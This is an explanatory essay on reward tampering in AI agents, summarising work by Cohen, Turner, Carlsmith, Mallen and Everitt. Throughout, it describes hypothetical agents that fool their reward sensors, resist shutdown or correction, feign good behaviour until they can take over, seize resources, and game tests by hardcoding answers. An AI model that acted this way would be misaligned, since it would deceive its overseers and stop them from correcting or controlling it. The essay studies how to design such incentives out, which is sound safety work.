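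The third assumption is that the agent does not initially find the proximal hypothesis far less plausible than the distal one. This is the most doubtful of the four assumptions that lead to the photograph. Cohen says it fails for a chess program, because "I get reward when I win" is very simple, while the proximal alternative has to include planet Earth and a computer that evaluates the game. But an assistant that already models cameras, computers and people needs only a small addition to represent the hypothesis that its reward depends on the image.

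AIXI halves the initial weight of a hypothesis for every extra bit needed to write it down as a program. If an agent follows that rule and has only these two hypotheses, the break-even credence of 0.0015 corresponds to a proximal hypothesis nine or ten bits longer than its rival. Making the horizon a thousand times longer makes up for only about ten more bits. A long future will therefore give an assistant a reason to take control of its reward if its proximal hypothesis needs just one extra clause to describe its camera, but will make practically no difference to a chess program whose proximal hypothesis would have to describe the Earth from scratch. Trained neural networks don't follow this rule exactly, and nobody can yet say which hypothesis about reward would be simpler for one of them to represent.

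Fourth, the agent must be able to experiment without losing much reward. Cohen thinks a highly intelligent agent can usually find a way to do this. An assistant, for example, could cover its lens for a second while the user is out. The assumption fails for an agent that maximises only its next few rewards, so short planning horizons are a possible remedy. A chess program would also struggle to experiment, because it can only move pieces.

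Cohen's fifth assumption concerns the agent's power. If an agent has a rich enough range of actions, some course of action probably lets it take over the world, and a sufficiently advanced agent is likely to find that course. An interviewer pointed out that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen thinks careful physical isolation could make the assumption false, but most useful jobs give a system some way to affect the outside world.

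The sixth is that an advanced agent can beat a weaker one in any game that it is possible to win. Here people and the agent compete for resources, since people want energy to grow food and the agent wants it to protect its reward. People might have other AI systems on their side, so the assumption is less obvious than it sounds. Cohen replies that if those systems are also reward maximisers, the advanced agent can offer them maximal reward for ever to stay out of its way, and they have no reason to refuse. He also thinks that setting two agents against each other would be unstable, because the first to gain an edge would win. The offer of reward works only on systems that want reward.

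### Whether a tamperer falls idle

Suppose the photograph is glued in place and the reward is 1 at every step. On one view, the assistant then has all the reward it can get, so it stops doing housework and does no further harm.

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, an early paper on the goals of advanced AI, suggests a version of this view in which a reward-maximising agent that wireheads may never become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware. In the discussion with Tyler, Welch similarly suggested that if machines succumb to wireheading once they reach a certain intelligence, that may limit how intelligent they can become.

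*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) used a standard algorithm to train agents on a satiation signal, a reward like the relief of hunger, whose total was provably capped. In both tasks, the agents learned to relieve their needs without solving the task, although solving it would have been optimal at every setting checked. The cap on reward therefore did not prevent wireheading. But because the agents had learned a habit that earned less reward than the best available plan, they are poor evidence about what a far-sighted planner would do.

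Cohen and his co-authors think such a planner would be very active. The University of Oxford item compares the agent to a heroin addict, except that the stimulus doesn't impair the agent's thinking. Ring and Orseau had already noticed this about their reinforcement-learning agent. It only has to overwrite the reward part of each observation, so it still sees the world clearly, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents blind themselves.

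An agent can foresee events that might end its reward. Somebody may take the photograph down or switch the computer off, or a comet might hit the house. In Cohen's example, an agent that cares only about expected reward will cut the risk of losing it over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million if it can. More energy can always reduce the risk a little further, so, according to The Conversation, the agent would want all the energy on Earth to fortify its camera. People would lose the energy they need to live, and the agent would see the user whose smile it was first rewarded for only as someone who might remove the photograph.

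An interviewer objected that an agent clever enough to build comet defences could hack its own code more easily. Cohen replied that the hack wouldn't be enough, because an agent that sets its reward to the maximum in memory today can still expect people to shut it down tomorrow, so it has to secure the computer as well. He similarly rejected the suggestion that the agent could make itself forget every reward it had missed, because no hypothesis that fits its experience predicts more reward from forgetting.

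In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau reached a similar result for agents whose code the world can rewrite. In their simple case, the agent either keeps its program or turns into a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and receives no reward. With a delusion box, the agent receives full reward for exactly as long as its program survives. Its best policy for obtaining reward is then the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) adds that an agent which has found an easy way to high reward "won't be inclined to stop", and that putting a human in the reward loop gives the agent an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

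Another invented example shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose the assistant earns 1 point per step for 1,000 steps while the photograph stays up, and at each step there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that somebody takes it down for good. The assistant can expect about 952 points. Locking the door could recover most of the missing 48, so the assistant gains by doing it even if it loses a few points in the process. If the risk is already down to one in ten million per step, the expected loss is only about 0.05 points, and an assistant that would have to give up a tenth of a point to reduce the risk further does better to leave it alone. But if the assistant loses no reward by guarding the photograph, because the photograph stays up while it works, then it gains from any reduction in risk and never has a reason to stop. Cohen makes the same point about energy. People feel that using it is bad,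 but it is unclear how anyone would build that feeling into an agent.

If a reward maximiser plans over a long horizon, the argument that it will guard its reward is stronger than the argument that it won't. The objection that it may lack a self-model is weak, because the agent doesn't need a concept of itself to predict that the reward stops when a certain computer loses power. It is less certain that the agent would go from guarding the camera to seizing the world's energy. An attempted takeover could fail and lead to the shutdown it was meant to prevent, so it makes sense only if it is less risky than leaving people alone.

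Cohen accepts a version of this. He thinks people would switch off a somewhat advanced agent that can't take over the world if it did anything that looked bad, so it would do better to behave. If he is right, Bostrom's worry about the treacherous turn applies here too, since reward maximisers of middling ability will look well-behaved as long as people can stop them.

### Whether trained systems maximise reward at all

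These arguments concern reward maximisers, and a trained system may not be one. The AI researcher Alex Turner argues that reward shapes a system's behaviour without becoming its goal, as with the assistant that tells jokes out of habit.

Cohen answered this in the Hear This Idea interview by suggesting that people briefly stop using the word "reward". An agent that plays unfamiliar games must treat an observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do. That observation arrives through a physical channel, which the agent can interfere with. According to Cohen, "it just wants to win at chess" and "it is convinced that reward comes from winning at chess" describe the same agent. The second wording makes it clear that the agent needs an enormous built-in bias towards one hypothesis, and that designers must find out whether it has one.

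He also argues from competence. If a system will collect reward far better than any person could, he asks, "is that really going to happen without trying?"

His reply is convincing for a system that has to learn its task from feedback it receives as it works, but less so for one that stops learning before anyone uses it. Today's language models typically receive no reward while they answer a user. They work out what to do from the request, and they do a great deal of useful work that way. Cohen expects agents that can't see their reward while in use to be of limited value in some settings, but that leaves plenty of others where they would do well. He also extends the argument to a chatbot that takes a user's "perfect, that's great" as its guide and tries to get the user to say those words by any means. This assumes that the chatbot pursues the praise itself, but it might instead pursue the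 good work that usually earns it.

The interviewers raised human evolution as a counterexample, since it selected for having descendants but produced people who use contraception. Cohen replied that evolution is a slow and clumsy optimiser that selects only on lives people have actually lived, and that sperm banks are too recent for it to have adapted people to them. He argued that a training algorithm can use a model of the world to simulate such cases in advance and correct the system's behaviour in them. He concedes that poor selection, with long gaps between updates, might produce something that isn't a reward maximiser in any meaningful sense, but he expects better algorithms to remove that problem.

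Training on imagined cases can also discourage tampering. Training will strengthen the habit of reaching for photographs if the model scores an imagined photograph over the lens as a 1, but the designers can have the model score it as a 0. Training will then weaken the habit, at least for photographs and whatever else the designers thought to include.

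## The view that training on reward does not produce a desire for reward

Cohen starts from an agent that wants reward and works out what the agent would do to get it. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes that starting point. He thinks many researchers have confused the number that training uses to change a system with something the system wants, and he blames the word "reward" for much of the confusion.

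Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. A household assistant like this would choose a photograph in front of the camera over a delighted user whom the camera can't see. The definition covers any system that chooses this way, whether or not its network contains an explicit representation of reward. He predicts that training will not generally produce such systems.

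### What reward does to a network

The essay is mainly about policy-gradient methods, a family of training algorithms that includes PPO, a common choice for language models. The simplest version makes one adjustment after each action:

Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers), and Δθ is the change to them. The learning rate, α, is a small number that developers choose to control the size of each adjustment. R is the reward. π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took, a, in situation s. The last term, ∇ log π(a | s), is the gradient of the logarithm of that probability. It lists, for each parameter, how fast the logarithm would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Moving the parameters in this direction makes the same action more likely in similar situations.

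Suppose a toy network has one parameter, θ, and chooses between telling a joke and keeping quiet. The probability of a joke is 1/(1 + e^−θ), so at θ = 0 it is 0.5, and the gradient of its logarithm is also 0.5. The network tells a joke, the user smiles, and the reward R is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, θ rises by 0.05 and the probability of a joke rises to about 0.512. If the user had not smiled, R would have been 0 and θ would not have changed. Developers usually subtract the average reward from R first, so that a joke that falls flat gets a negative value and makes jokes less likely. When rewards keep arriving after an action, R is replaced by the return, the sum of those rewards, often with more distant ones given less weight.

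R enters this calculation only as a multiplier. The training program applies it after the action, and the network doesn't need to receive, predict or represent it for the rule to work. The adjustment tends to strengthen whatever in the network produced the joke. If that was a habit of joking at breakfast, the habit gets stronger. If the network had instead calculated how to raise the score, that calculation would get stronger too, but the rule doesn't put it there.

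The rule also depends only on actions the system takes. Suppose the assistant has a one-in-a-billion chance at each step of covering the camera with a photograph. Over a million training steps, there is about a 99.9 per cent chance that it never does so. In that case, the reward it would have received for covering the camera has no effect on the network, however large that reward is.

Now suppose that earlier training on text, including stories about machines that fool their sensors, has raised the probability that the assistant covers the camera with a photograph to one in a thousand. It would then do so about a thousand times in a million steps even if training didn't raise the probability further, which it would. If a photograph earns 1, honest service earns 0.6, and the training program subtracts 0.6 from each reward, then with a learning rate of 0.1 each photograph raises the odds of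 another by about 4 per cent. The probability rises slowly at first and then faster, reaching one half after roughly 25,000 steps. Starting from one in a billion, it would take about 25 billion steps.

After this, the assistant has a strong habit of covering cameras. Whether that habit amounts to a desire for reward depends on what was happening in the network when the assistant picked up the photograph.

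### Turner's case

Turner illustrates this with the example of going out for pizza with friends. When you take a bite, your brain releases reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "the shop is nearby" and "it will be fun to see everyone". Hardly any of those thoughts are about reward. Someone who went because "eating pizza sure will activate my reward circuitry" would have that thought strengthened instead, and might eventually come to care about reward for its own sake. Turner accepts that some people do care about reward in this way, but he doesn't think it is the normal result.

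Turner renames reward the "cognition-updater" to remove the word's pleasant associations. In his example, a person presses the cognition-updater button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and the robot gets better at noticing rubbish and putting it away. The robot later works out what the button does, and Turner asks why it would then seize the button. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but nothing in the robot's history has made it want that.

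If the robot wants tidy rooms and can foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses the button instead of tidying, it has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner thinks most people don't wirehead for the same reason. They care about things such as their dogs, and can see that the person they would become might not. On this account, foresight protects whatever values the system already has, which is desirable only if those values are decent. Foresight also doesn't help a robot that presses the button by accident before it can predict the consequences, so Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until it can.

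Some reinforcement-learning algorithms are proven to eventually find the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that these proofs require conditions that the real world doesn't satisfy, such as trying every action, and a robot that tried everything would soon destroy itself. If the proofs applied to people, anyone for whom cocaine was rewarding enough would eventually cross the world to take it. He agrees that AIXI would wirehead, but he knows of no real training method that produces agents closer and closer to AIXI. If he is right, the delusion-box results describe agents that ordinary training may never produce.

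Part of the disagreement may be over wording. Turner recounts challenging the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio at a workshop, where Bengio argued that reinforcement learning trains reward maximisers and cited the paper by Cohen and his colleagues. One reader suggested that the two meant different things: Bengio that training searches for a policy with high reward, and Turner that the policy itself need not search for reward. Those claims are compatible. Turner answered that Bengio had been talking about how trained policies would behave in situations unlike their training, and the two do disagree about that.

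### What goes wrong if you reward an agent for making you smile?

Turner put this question to other researchers in August 2022. In his version, a person watches a capable agent through a webcam and presses the reward button whenever the agent makes them smile. The agent starts from a network that has already learned a lot about the world, and training continues until the agent is generally intelligent.

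Turner expects an agent trained on reward to develop many separate habits and preferences, each tied to a kind of situation, such as telling a joke when someone is near, with no single goal controlling its behaviour. One common prediction is that the agent will instead come to want reward, so it will wait until it is strong enough, kill the person rewarding it and press the reward button forever. Another is that it will come to want smiles, so it will paralyse the person's face into one. Turner thinks both are possible but improbable. He still thinks something probably goes wrong, though he can't say precisely what.

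Under all three answers, the household assistant tells the same jokes at breakfast, but its behavior differs when the user goes away for the weekend and leaves it running. If it wants reward, it props the photograph against the lens. If it wants her to smile, the photograph doesn't help, so it telephones her with jokes or, if it has enough power, manipulates her face. If it has only habits, it may tidy the kitchen, because nobody is there to trigger the joking.

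Several readers thought Turner's collection of habits was the least likely outcome. They argued that training tends to favour compact solutions, and that a general problem-solver with a few simple goals takes up less of a network than thousands of separate habits. This would leave smiles and reward as candidate goals, along with anything else that almost always accompanied them in training. A defender of Turner's view replied that a network could also store a compact rule for generating goals to suit the situation, which is roughly how he thought people work. Planning everything from scratch is also slow, so stored habits save computation. One participant found the compactness argument intuitive but knew of no explicit evidence that a planner with a simple goal is more compact than a bundle of habits.

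Another reader accepted that weaker systems would have a patchwork of this kind but expected it to merge into large-scale goals as the systems became more intelligent. Someone who had often used such scenarios said he had never meant the paralysed face as a prediction. His point was that nobody knew how to rule out that outcome or something equally bad. Turner's argument gives reasons to think the outcome unlikely but does not rule it out.

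### Agents that plan

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to *model-free* policy-gradient training, in which the algorithm doesn't plan with an explicit model of the world. Critics consider this a serious restriction because the most capable systems reason and plan. One critic complained that readers had come to believe a much broader claim than Turner had shown.

Turner and a critic dispute this point in the comments. Turner imagines an agent that earned 1 point for each raspberry during training and now learns that a maze contains a blueberry worth 100 points. He argues that a reflective agent could stay out of the maze because it would foresee that the reward would train it to seek blueberries and collect fewer raspberries. The critic replied that this was bizarre because an agent that can predict how a reward will change its network can also predict the reward, so any sensible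 planner would fetch the blueberry.

Another reader defended Turner by distinguishing what an agent predicts from what motivates it. The agent may know that the blueberry brings 100 points and still choose raspberries, because it acts on a learned estimate of value that favours them. The critic replied that in efficient planning systems the algorithm keeps correcting that estimate towards predicted reward, so the estimate would soon favour the blueberry.

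Both are right about some designs. If the program scores each plan by the reward it predicts, the agent is a reward maximiser by construction, and Turner's argument doesn't apply to it. But a language model that has learned to plan need not score its plans that way, because the goals it plans for come from the same training that produced its other habits.

### What Turner kept and withdrew

By December 2025, language models had exploited their tests often enough that people were asking Turner whether reward was the target after all. He still held that the definition of reward doesn't make it a trained system's goal, that reward functions in realistic settings don't express goals, and that reinforcement learning won't produce systems that pursue the reward signal above everything else. Only the last claim is a prediction, and he thinks the experiments so far support it. When a model writes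 the expected answers into its code without solving the problem, he calls this specification gaming, since a system could do this to look successful rather than because it cares about reward.

He withdrew his 2022 argument that thoughts about reward were no more likely than any others to be present early in training, when the system's values were forming. He had asked why a robot that puts rubbish away in a blue room would think "this leads to reward" any sooner than "this leads to the wall being blue". The question is reasonable for a robot that starts with a random network and has no concept of reward, but a language model has read about rewards, graders and machines that cheat before its first step of reinforcement learning. It may be thinking about what will score well when it produces some of its first good answers, in which case training will strengthen that thought.

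Turner had warned in the original essay that he had not analysed this case. It matters for the camera example because training on text can make the act more likely and also supply the reason for it. An assistant that covers the lens while thinking about its score can learn to pursue the score as well as to cover the lens.

He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, for two further reasons. Models may have learned from their training text that clever AIs pursue reward, and may then imitate such AIs. Models have also turned out to be easier to steer than he expected, so a developer could probably make one prioritise reward just by telling it to.

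He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimiser. He has said he would be proved wrong by a trained system that chose reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70 per cent of the time, across varied tasks. The system would also have to do this without instructions or demonstrations that taught it to, and it would have to interfere with the reward signal itself. The test is demanding, since an assistant that chose every word to please its scorer but never touched the scoring would not count.

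### Why selection might favour reward-seeking anyway

Someone who accepts everything Turner says about the update rule can still expect reward-seeking, because training keeps strengthening whatever earns more reward. A system that understands its situation well enough to work out what will score highly will earn more than one that just tries to do the task, whenever the two act differently. They often will, because it is extremely hard to score a task perfectly.

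Suppose the user is miserable one day in twenty, and on that day flattery makes her smile where honest company would not. A sincere assistant earns an average reward of 0.6 every day. An assistant that aims at reward earns 0.6 on nineteen days and 1 on the twentieth, for an average of 0.62. The difference is small, but each time it appears, training pushes the assistant toward aiming at reward.

Turner replies that selecting for something doesn't guarantee a desire for it, and gives the example of evolution, which Cohen's interviewers also raised. He also argues that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If reward comes only from reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, an agent that wants red objects scores as well as one that wants reward.

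The second reply works as long as the accompaniment is perfect. In the flattery case it isn't, and the sincere assistant scores lower. But an otherwise sincere assistant with a habit of flattering miserable people averages 0.62, the same as the reward-seeker. The reward-seeker scores higher only when it meets a new kind of opportunity for which the other assistant has no habit yet. So the selection argument is weak for an assistant that spends its whole training in one kitchen, and considerably stronger for a language model trained on a huge range of tasks. Turner allowed for something like this in 2022, when he wrote that on a broad curriculum every task might reinforce thinking about reward, while each specialised skill is reinforced only by its own task.

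Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, agrees with Turner that the training process doesn't settle what a system will want, but thinks it natural to give special weight to goals close to reward. Such goals lead to highly rewarded behaviour, especially in a system that understands its training. Developers can also train away many of the alternatives. If a system is driven by curiosity, they can train it in situations where acting on curiosity lowers its reward, which will weaken the drive. They can't weaken a desire for reward that way, because it leads the system to do whatever they reward.

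Carlsmith uses "training-gamers" for systems that understand how developers are training them and deliberately try to do well in that process. He compares them to an engineer who works for good performance reviews and doesn't care about the widgets. The engineer might value the reviews themselves or want the raise that follows. Carlsmith calls a system that games its training in order to gain power later a "schemer". He puts the probability of producing one at about 25 per cent if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed system that is somewhat more capable than humans. A schemer may place no value on reward itself, in which case it would pass Turner's test even though it behaves in training exactly like a system that fails.

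An engineer who simply wants to make the kind of widget that earns good reviews corresponds to what Carlsmith calls a "training saint". The camera and its program reward smiles, so a household assistant that was a training saint would want smiles. It would have no reason to fool the camera with a photograph, but it might well drug the user's tea to make them smile. So even if training never produces a desire for reward, an assistant that wants the proxy can still endanger the user.

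### Which reward, and for how long

Carlsmith points out that a system that wants reward might care about the sensor readings, the evaluator's judgement or the number in a database. It might even care about how the scoring process of 2023 *would* have rated its behaviour, even if its developers later use a different process. An assistant with that goal would gain little by tampering with today's camera. Carlsmith thinks this goal is less likely than one tied to the current process, since training would correct the system whenever the two processes gave different scores.

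He also thinks people move too quickly from wanting reward now to wanting it for ever. Training only pushes a system to care about consequences within an *episode*, the period in which an action's results still affect how training adjusts the system. If an assistant's episode ends at midnight, training gives it no direct reason to care whether anybody removes the photograph next week. Cohen's agent, which defends its reward against comets for a million years, needs a longer-lasting desire than this training pressure produces. But some training uses long episodes, and a system might come to care about what happens after them for other reasons.

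In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Alex Mallen argues that reward is not special even within the selection argument. He defines a fitness-seeker as a system that wants training to select it, or wants something that leads almost directly to selection, such as reward. One fitness-seeker might want reward for the whole episode, another might want only the return on its current action, and a third might want to be the system that developers deploy. Each has a single simple goal that works across every task, and unlike a schemer, it doesn't have to reason from a distant aim back to the need for a good score.

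Which of these does best can depend on the details of the update rule. PPO, for example, usually stops an action's probability from changing by more than about 20 per cent in one step. Beyond that point extra reward has no effect on the network, so a system that took large risks for an enormous reward could do worse than one that aimed directly at being selected.

The distinction matters most when developers try to catch such systems. They could honestly offer a system full control of its own reward in an isolated container and see whether it accepts. A system that wants reward now should accept if it believes the offer, even if it knows that developers will retrain it afterwards. One that wants to stay in use would refuse and keep looking well-behaved. If developers keep training until no system accepts, they may end up with one that wants to stay in use.

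Mallen considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. Developers can, for instance, tell a model during training that exploiting the scoring is allowed, so that a well-meaning model doesn't learn to disobey by doing it. He also recognises that training could produce "kludges", bundles of narrower motives that happen to score as well as anything else, which are close to what Turner expects. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to this argument, explains why the difference between a reward-seeker and a kludge matters even when they behave identically in training. A capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward whenever they became available, while a kludge fitted to its training is unlikely to try a strategy unlike anything it has done before.

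The same follow-up concedes that the selection argument leaves out what happens when a system reflects on its own motives, and that this reflection might matter more than anything in training. Turner expects a reflective system to protect its existing values. Mallen expects short-sighted goals such as "maximise current reward" to give way to longer-term ones, because a system that cares only about the present has little reason to preserve its own motives.

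## The view that the incentive to tamper can be designed out

Turner and Mallen disagree about what goals a system acquires through training. Everitt and colleagues instead ask whether an engineer who deliberately builds a planner can give it a goal that makes tampering pointless. In work first released in 2019 and revised in 2021, they conclude that this is possible under certain assumptions.

Proponents of this view accept that an ordinary reward maximiser may well tamper. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an optimal agent of this kind resists being switched off whenever continuing to run is worth more to it, and that it will rewire itself if doing so guarantees a high enough reward at every later step. Proponents want to remove the incentive because a clever enough agent may get past safeguards, whereas an agent with nothing to gain from tampering has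 no reason to try, however clever it becomes.

### Following the arrows from action to reward

To find out what an agent stands to gain, Everitt and colleagues draw a causal influence diagram. Squares mark the agent's decisions, diamonds mark what it maximises, and circles mark everything else that matters. A solid arrow means that one thing may affect another, while a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. Leaving out most of the detail, the diagram for the household assistant contains two chains:

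action → user's mood → smile → image → reward

action → scoring program → reward

The designers want the assistant to earn its reward through the user's mood. Earning it by changing the scoring program is reward-function tampering.

An agent can have an instrumental goal to control something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to its reward. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, proved this for problems with a single decision. On their definition, an agent has an incentive to control X if, for every optimal policy,

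E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

Here E[U] is the expected utility of following the policy. E[U(X_d)] is the expected utility if X took the value that some decision d would have given it, while the actual decision still produced all its other effects. If no path leads from the decision to X, d can't give X a different value. If no path leads from X to the utility, changing X doesn't change the utility. In both cases the two sides are equal and there is no incentive.

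Their example is a system that chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so changing the opinions can change the reward. If emotional users click more predictably, the system may earn more by showing posts that stir up strong emotions. The proposed remedy is to reward the clicks that a separately trained model predicts instead of actual clicks. The system then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions, but it still gains by choosing posts the user would like. This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click on, so they suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone.

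There is no incentive if the diagram has no path, but a path means only that there may be an incentive, and the diagram doesn't show how strong it would be. The analysis also depends on someone drawing the arrows correctly. Even without an incentive, an agent can do damage by accident. For example, an assistant with no reason to touch the camera might knock it over while vacuuming.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

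Let Θ_t stand for the settings of the scoring program at step t, and R(S_t; Θ_t) for the reward that those settings give to the state of the world, S_t. At step k, a standard reward maximiser chooses the plan with the highest expected value of

R(S_{k+1}; Θ_{k+1}) + … + R(S_m; Θ_m)

It therefore gains if it can make the later settings more generous. Current-reward-function optimisation replaces this sum with

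R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + … + R(S_m; Θ_k)

Only the subscript on Θ has changed. The agent now judges every future state by the settings in force when it chooses. It might prefer different settings, but it can't change these, because they were in place before it acted.

Suppose the assistant has ten hours left, and honest service produces 100 smiling images an hour, worth one point each. It could instead spend the first hour rewriting the program to award 1,000 points for every image, whatever the image shows. The camera takes 3,600 images an hour, so a standard reward maximiser expects 32.4 million points from the rewrite and 1,000 from honest service. An agent that judges the future by today's program still counts one point for each later image that shows a smile and none for the others. Even if it returns to honest service straight after the rewrite, it expects only 900 points, because the rewrite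 takes an hour.

Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who encountered the problem while designing a program that could rewrite any part of its own code, including its goal. The agent needs a way to calculate the reward for a state that hasn't happened yet, which ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't provide. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes a planner that simulates the states each policy would lead to and scores them with the current reward function. This planner is easiest to build when the agent already has the function's definition.

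The design creates a new problem, because the agent's goal changes whenever the settings change. An agent might spend the morning pushing rocks into a goal area and the afternoon pushing them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency and describe two ways for an agent to handle it.

A *TI-considering* agent takes into account that its later self may have different settings. It starts from the last step, works out what it would do there under each possible setting, and plans backwards. This usually gives it a reason to keep its settings, since a later self with the same settings will carry on its work. In the example above, the rewrite looks even worse to this agent. Once every image scores 1,000 points, its later self will have no reason to make anybody smile, so the agent may expect far fewer than 900 points.

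A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if it will control all its later actions and judge them by its present settings. This assumption is false whenever the settings change, but it gives the agent no reason to protect them, so the agent doesn't resist when the user changes them. Everitt and colleagues took this idea from Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's work on agents that people can safely interrupt.

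### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues compare these agents in a small grid. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and at each step it receives

Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each setting is either +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds, but the settings start reversed, at −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects both. Two other tiles let the agent flip the settings itself. Avoiding the user counts as tampering, and so does visiting those tiles.

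The grid holds one diamond and two rocks. If the goal area has room for all three, the reward per step at the end comes to:

| What the agent does | By the starting settings | By the final settings | By the intended settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets both to +1 and gathers everything | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Avoids the user and gathers both rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Passes the user and gathers the diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |

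A standard agent maximises the reward it will actually receive, so it sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything. The TI-considering agent judges outcomes by the starting parameters. By that measure, gathering both rocks is worth 2, while letting the user correct it leads to a result worth −1. It therefore leaves the parameters alone, walks round the user and gathers the rocks, which gives the designers the worst result in the table.

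The TI-ignoring agent also starts out with the goal of gathering rocks. It plans as if it will keep gathering them whatever happens to the settings, so a detour round the user would only waste time. It takes the direct route, the user corrects it, and it gathers diamonds from then on.

This agent accepts correction without looking for it. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent might never go there. If a setting tile lay on the shortest route, the agent would walk over it. An agent that treated the user's correction as evidence about the right goal would instead go to the user as soon as possible.

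An earlier paper with the same lead author, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), took a less favourable view of agents that ignore changes to themselves. It concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the consequences of its modifications and judges them by its current goal. In the paper's example, a chess agent finds a bug in its text interface that lets it type a command that permanently sets its utility to 1. A TI-considering agent would leave the command alone because it would foresee that typing it would make it stop trying to win. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to type the command, but also no reason to avoid typing it by accident.

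By 2021, Everitt and colleagues thought the choice depended on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. Letting the user change it seems more important for an assistant rewarded for human happiness, because nobody is likely to define happiness properly at the first attempt. A TI-considering assistant would try to keep the faulty definition.

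Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, report an experiment on another version of the grid, where diamonds are rewarded at first but the agent can push a word to make rocks count instead. There are more rocks than diamonds, and a standard agent soon learned to push the word. The agent using current-reward-function optimisation did not tamper. It collected less reward but was much better at gathering diamonds. The researchers had trained it to estimate separately how many rocks and how many diamonds would reach the goal area, and it maximised the estimate for whichever object was currently rewarded. This is a fair demonstration of the principle, but it depends on knowing in advance that the reward function could only ever reward rocks or diamonds.

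### Rewarding beliefs instead of images

An assistant that uses current-reward-function optimisation may leave its reward program unaltered and still give it false input, for example by holding a photograph of a smiling person up to the camera. The current program gives one point for any image it labels "smiling", so an assistant that judges outcomes by that program values the photograph as much as a real smile.

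*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes a design meant to remove the incentive to tamper. The agent first learns a model of the world from its actions and observations, then calculates its utility from the state of the model. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, whose happiness is one of his motives. Although he can't see or hear them, he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He judges this from his own model of the world, so he has a reason to avoid delusions that would make the model less accurate.

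Everitt and colleagues call rewards of this kind belief-based. Suppose the assistant's reward is the probability it assigns to its user being happy, currently 0.6. It puts a photograph of her smiling face in front of the camera. The camera will now show a smile whether she is happy or not, so the assistant learns nothing about her from the image and its reward stays at 0.6. A reward based on the image would have risen to 1. The photograph also hides her face, so the assistant loses information it could have used to help her. If the assistant instead makes her tea and has good reason to think that this cheers her up, its belief-based reward rises.

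Hibbard's second example shows how losing information can lower an agent's score. An agent scores a point each time it correctly predicts whether a switch will be on or off. The switch stays in the same position for four steps, then takes a new random position. An agent that watches the switch can predict three steps out of four with certainty and guess the other, so it averages 0.875 points per step. If the agent replaces its observations with ones it chooses, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5.

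Hibbard acknowledges that two examples are not a general proof. He adds that in a fully deterministic world, an agent that has learned the rules no longer needs to observe the world, so it has no reason to keep its observations accurate. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives a more general version of the result. An agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends on the underlying world as represented in its model and not on the delusion. But if its utility is defined as the reward signal, a delusion that fixes the signal at 1 achieves the goal perfectly. Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter that he thought his own proposal was different in spirit.

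For this to work, the reward function must be able to determine from the agent's beliefs whether the task is done, and those beliefs may be the internal numbers of a neural network. In a simple example from Everitt and colleagues, one model might represent 90 per cent confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first format would reward the opposite behaviour if the agent switched to the second. A TI-considering agent therefore has a reason to preserve its model as well as its goal, while a TI-ignoring one does not. If the reward function misinterprets some beliefs, the agent can still exploit the error by bringing about a state in which it holds those beliefs.

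The beliefs must also contain the relevant information. Training a model to predict future observations gives it no pressure to represent anything those observations could never reveal. A household model trained on camera images will learn about the user's moods to the extent that they show up later, in her face or in how much of her dinner she leaves, but it may learn nothing about a sadness she hides completely.

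In Hibbard's version, the designer has to write a description such as "John Smith is healthy" before the agent has learned its model, and the agent must then find what the description refers to in that model. If it finds nothing, the agent fails or keeps looking. If it matches "the user is happy" to how her face looks, it raises the same problem as the earlier dispute about recognising smiles, but the mistake is now inside the model. Accurate beliefs wouldn't have saved the pianist's ambition either, because once the machine has removed it, the machine correctly believes that she is content.

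Another approach is to calculate the reward from the whole history of the agent's actions and observations. The reward function could then detect that the assistant had picked up a photograph just before the smile appeared. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, because the function can give reward only while the agent follows that policy. But anyone who could write such a function could more easily program the policy directly. To be useful, a reward function would have to identify good results that the designer had not planned step by step.

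### Three assumptions and what breaks them

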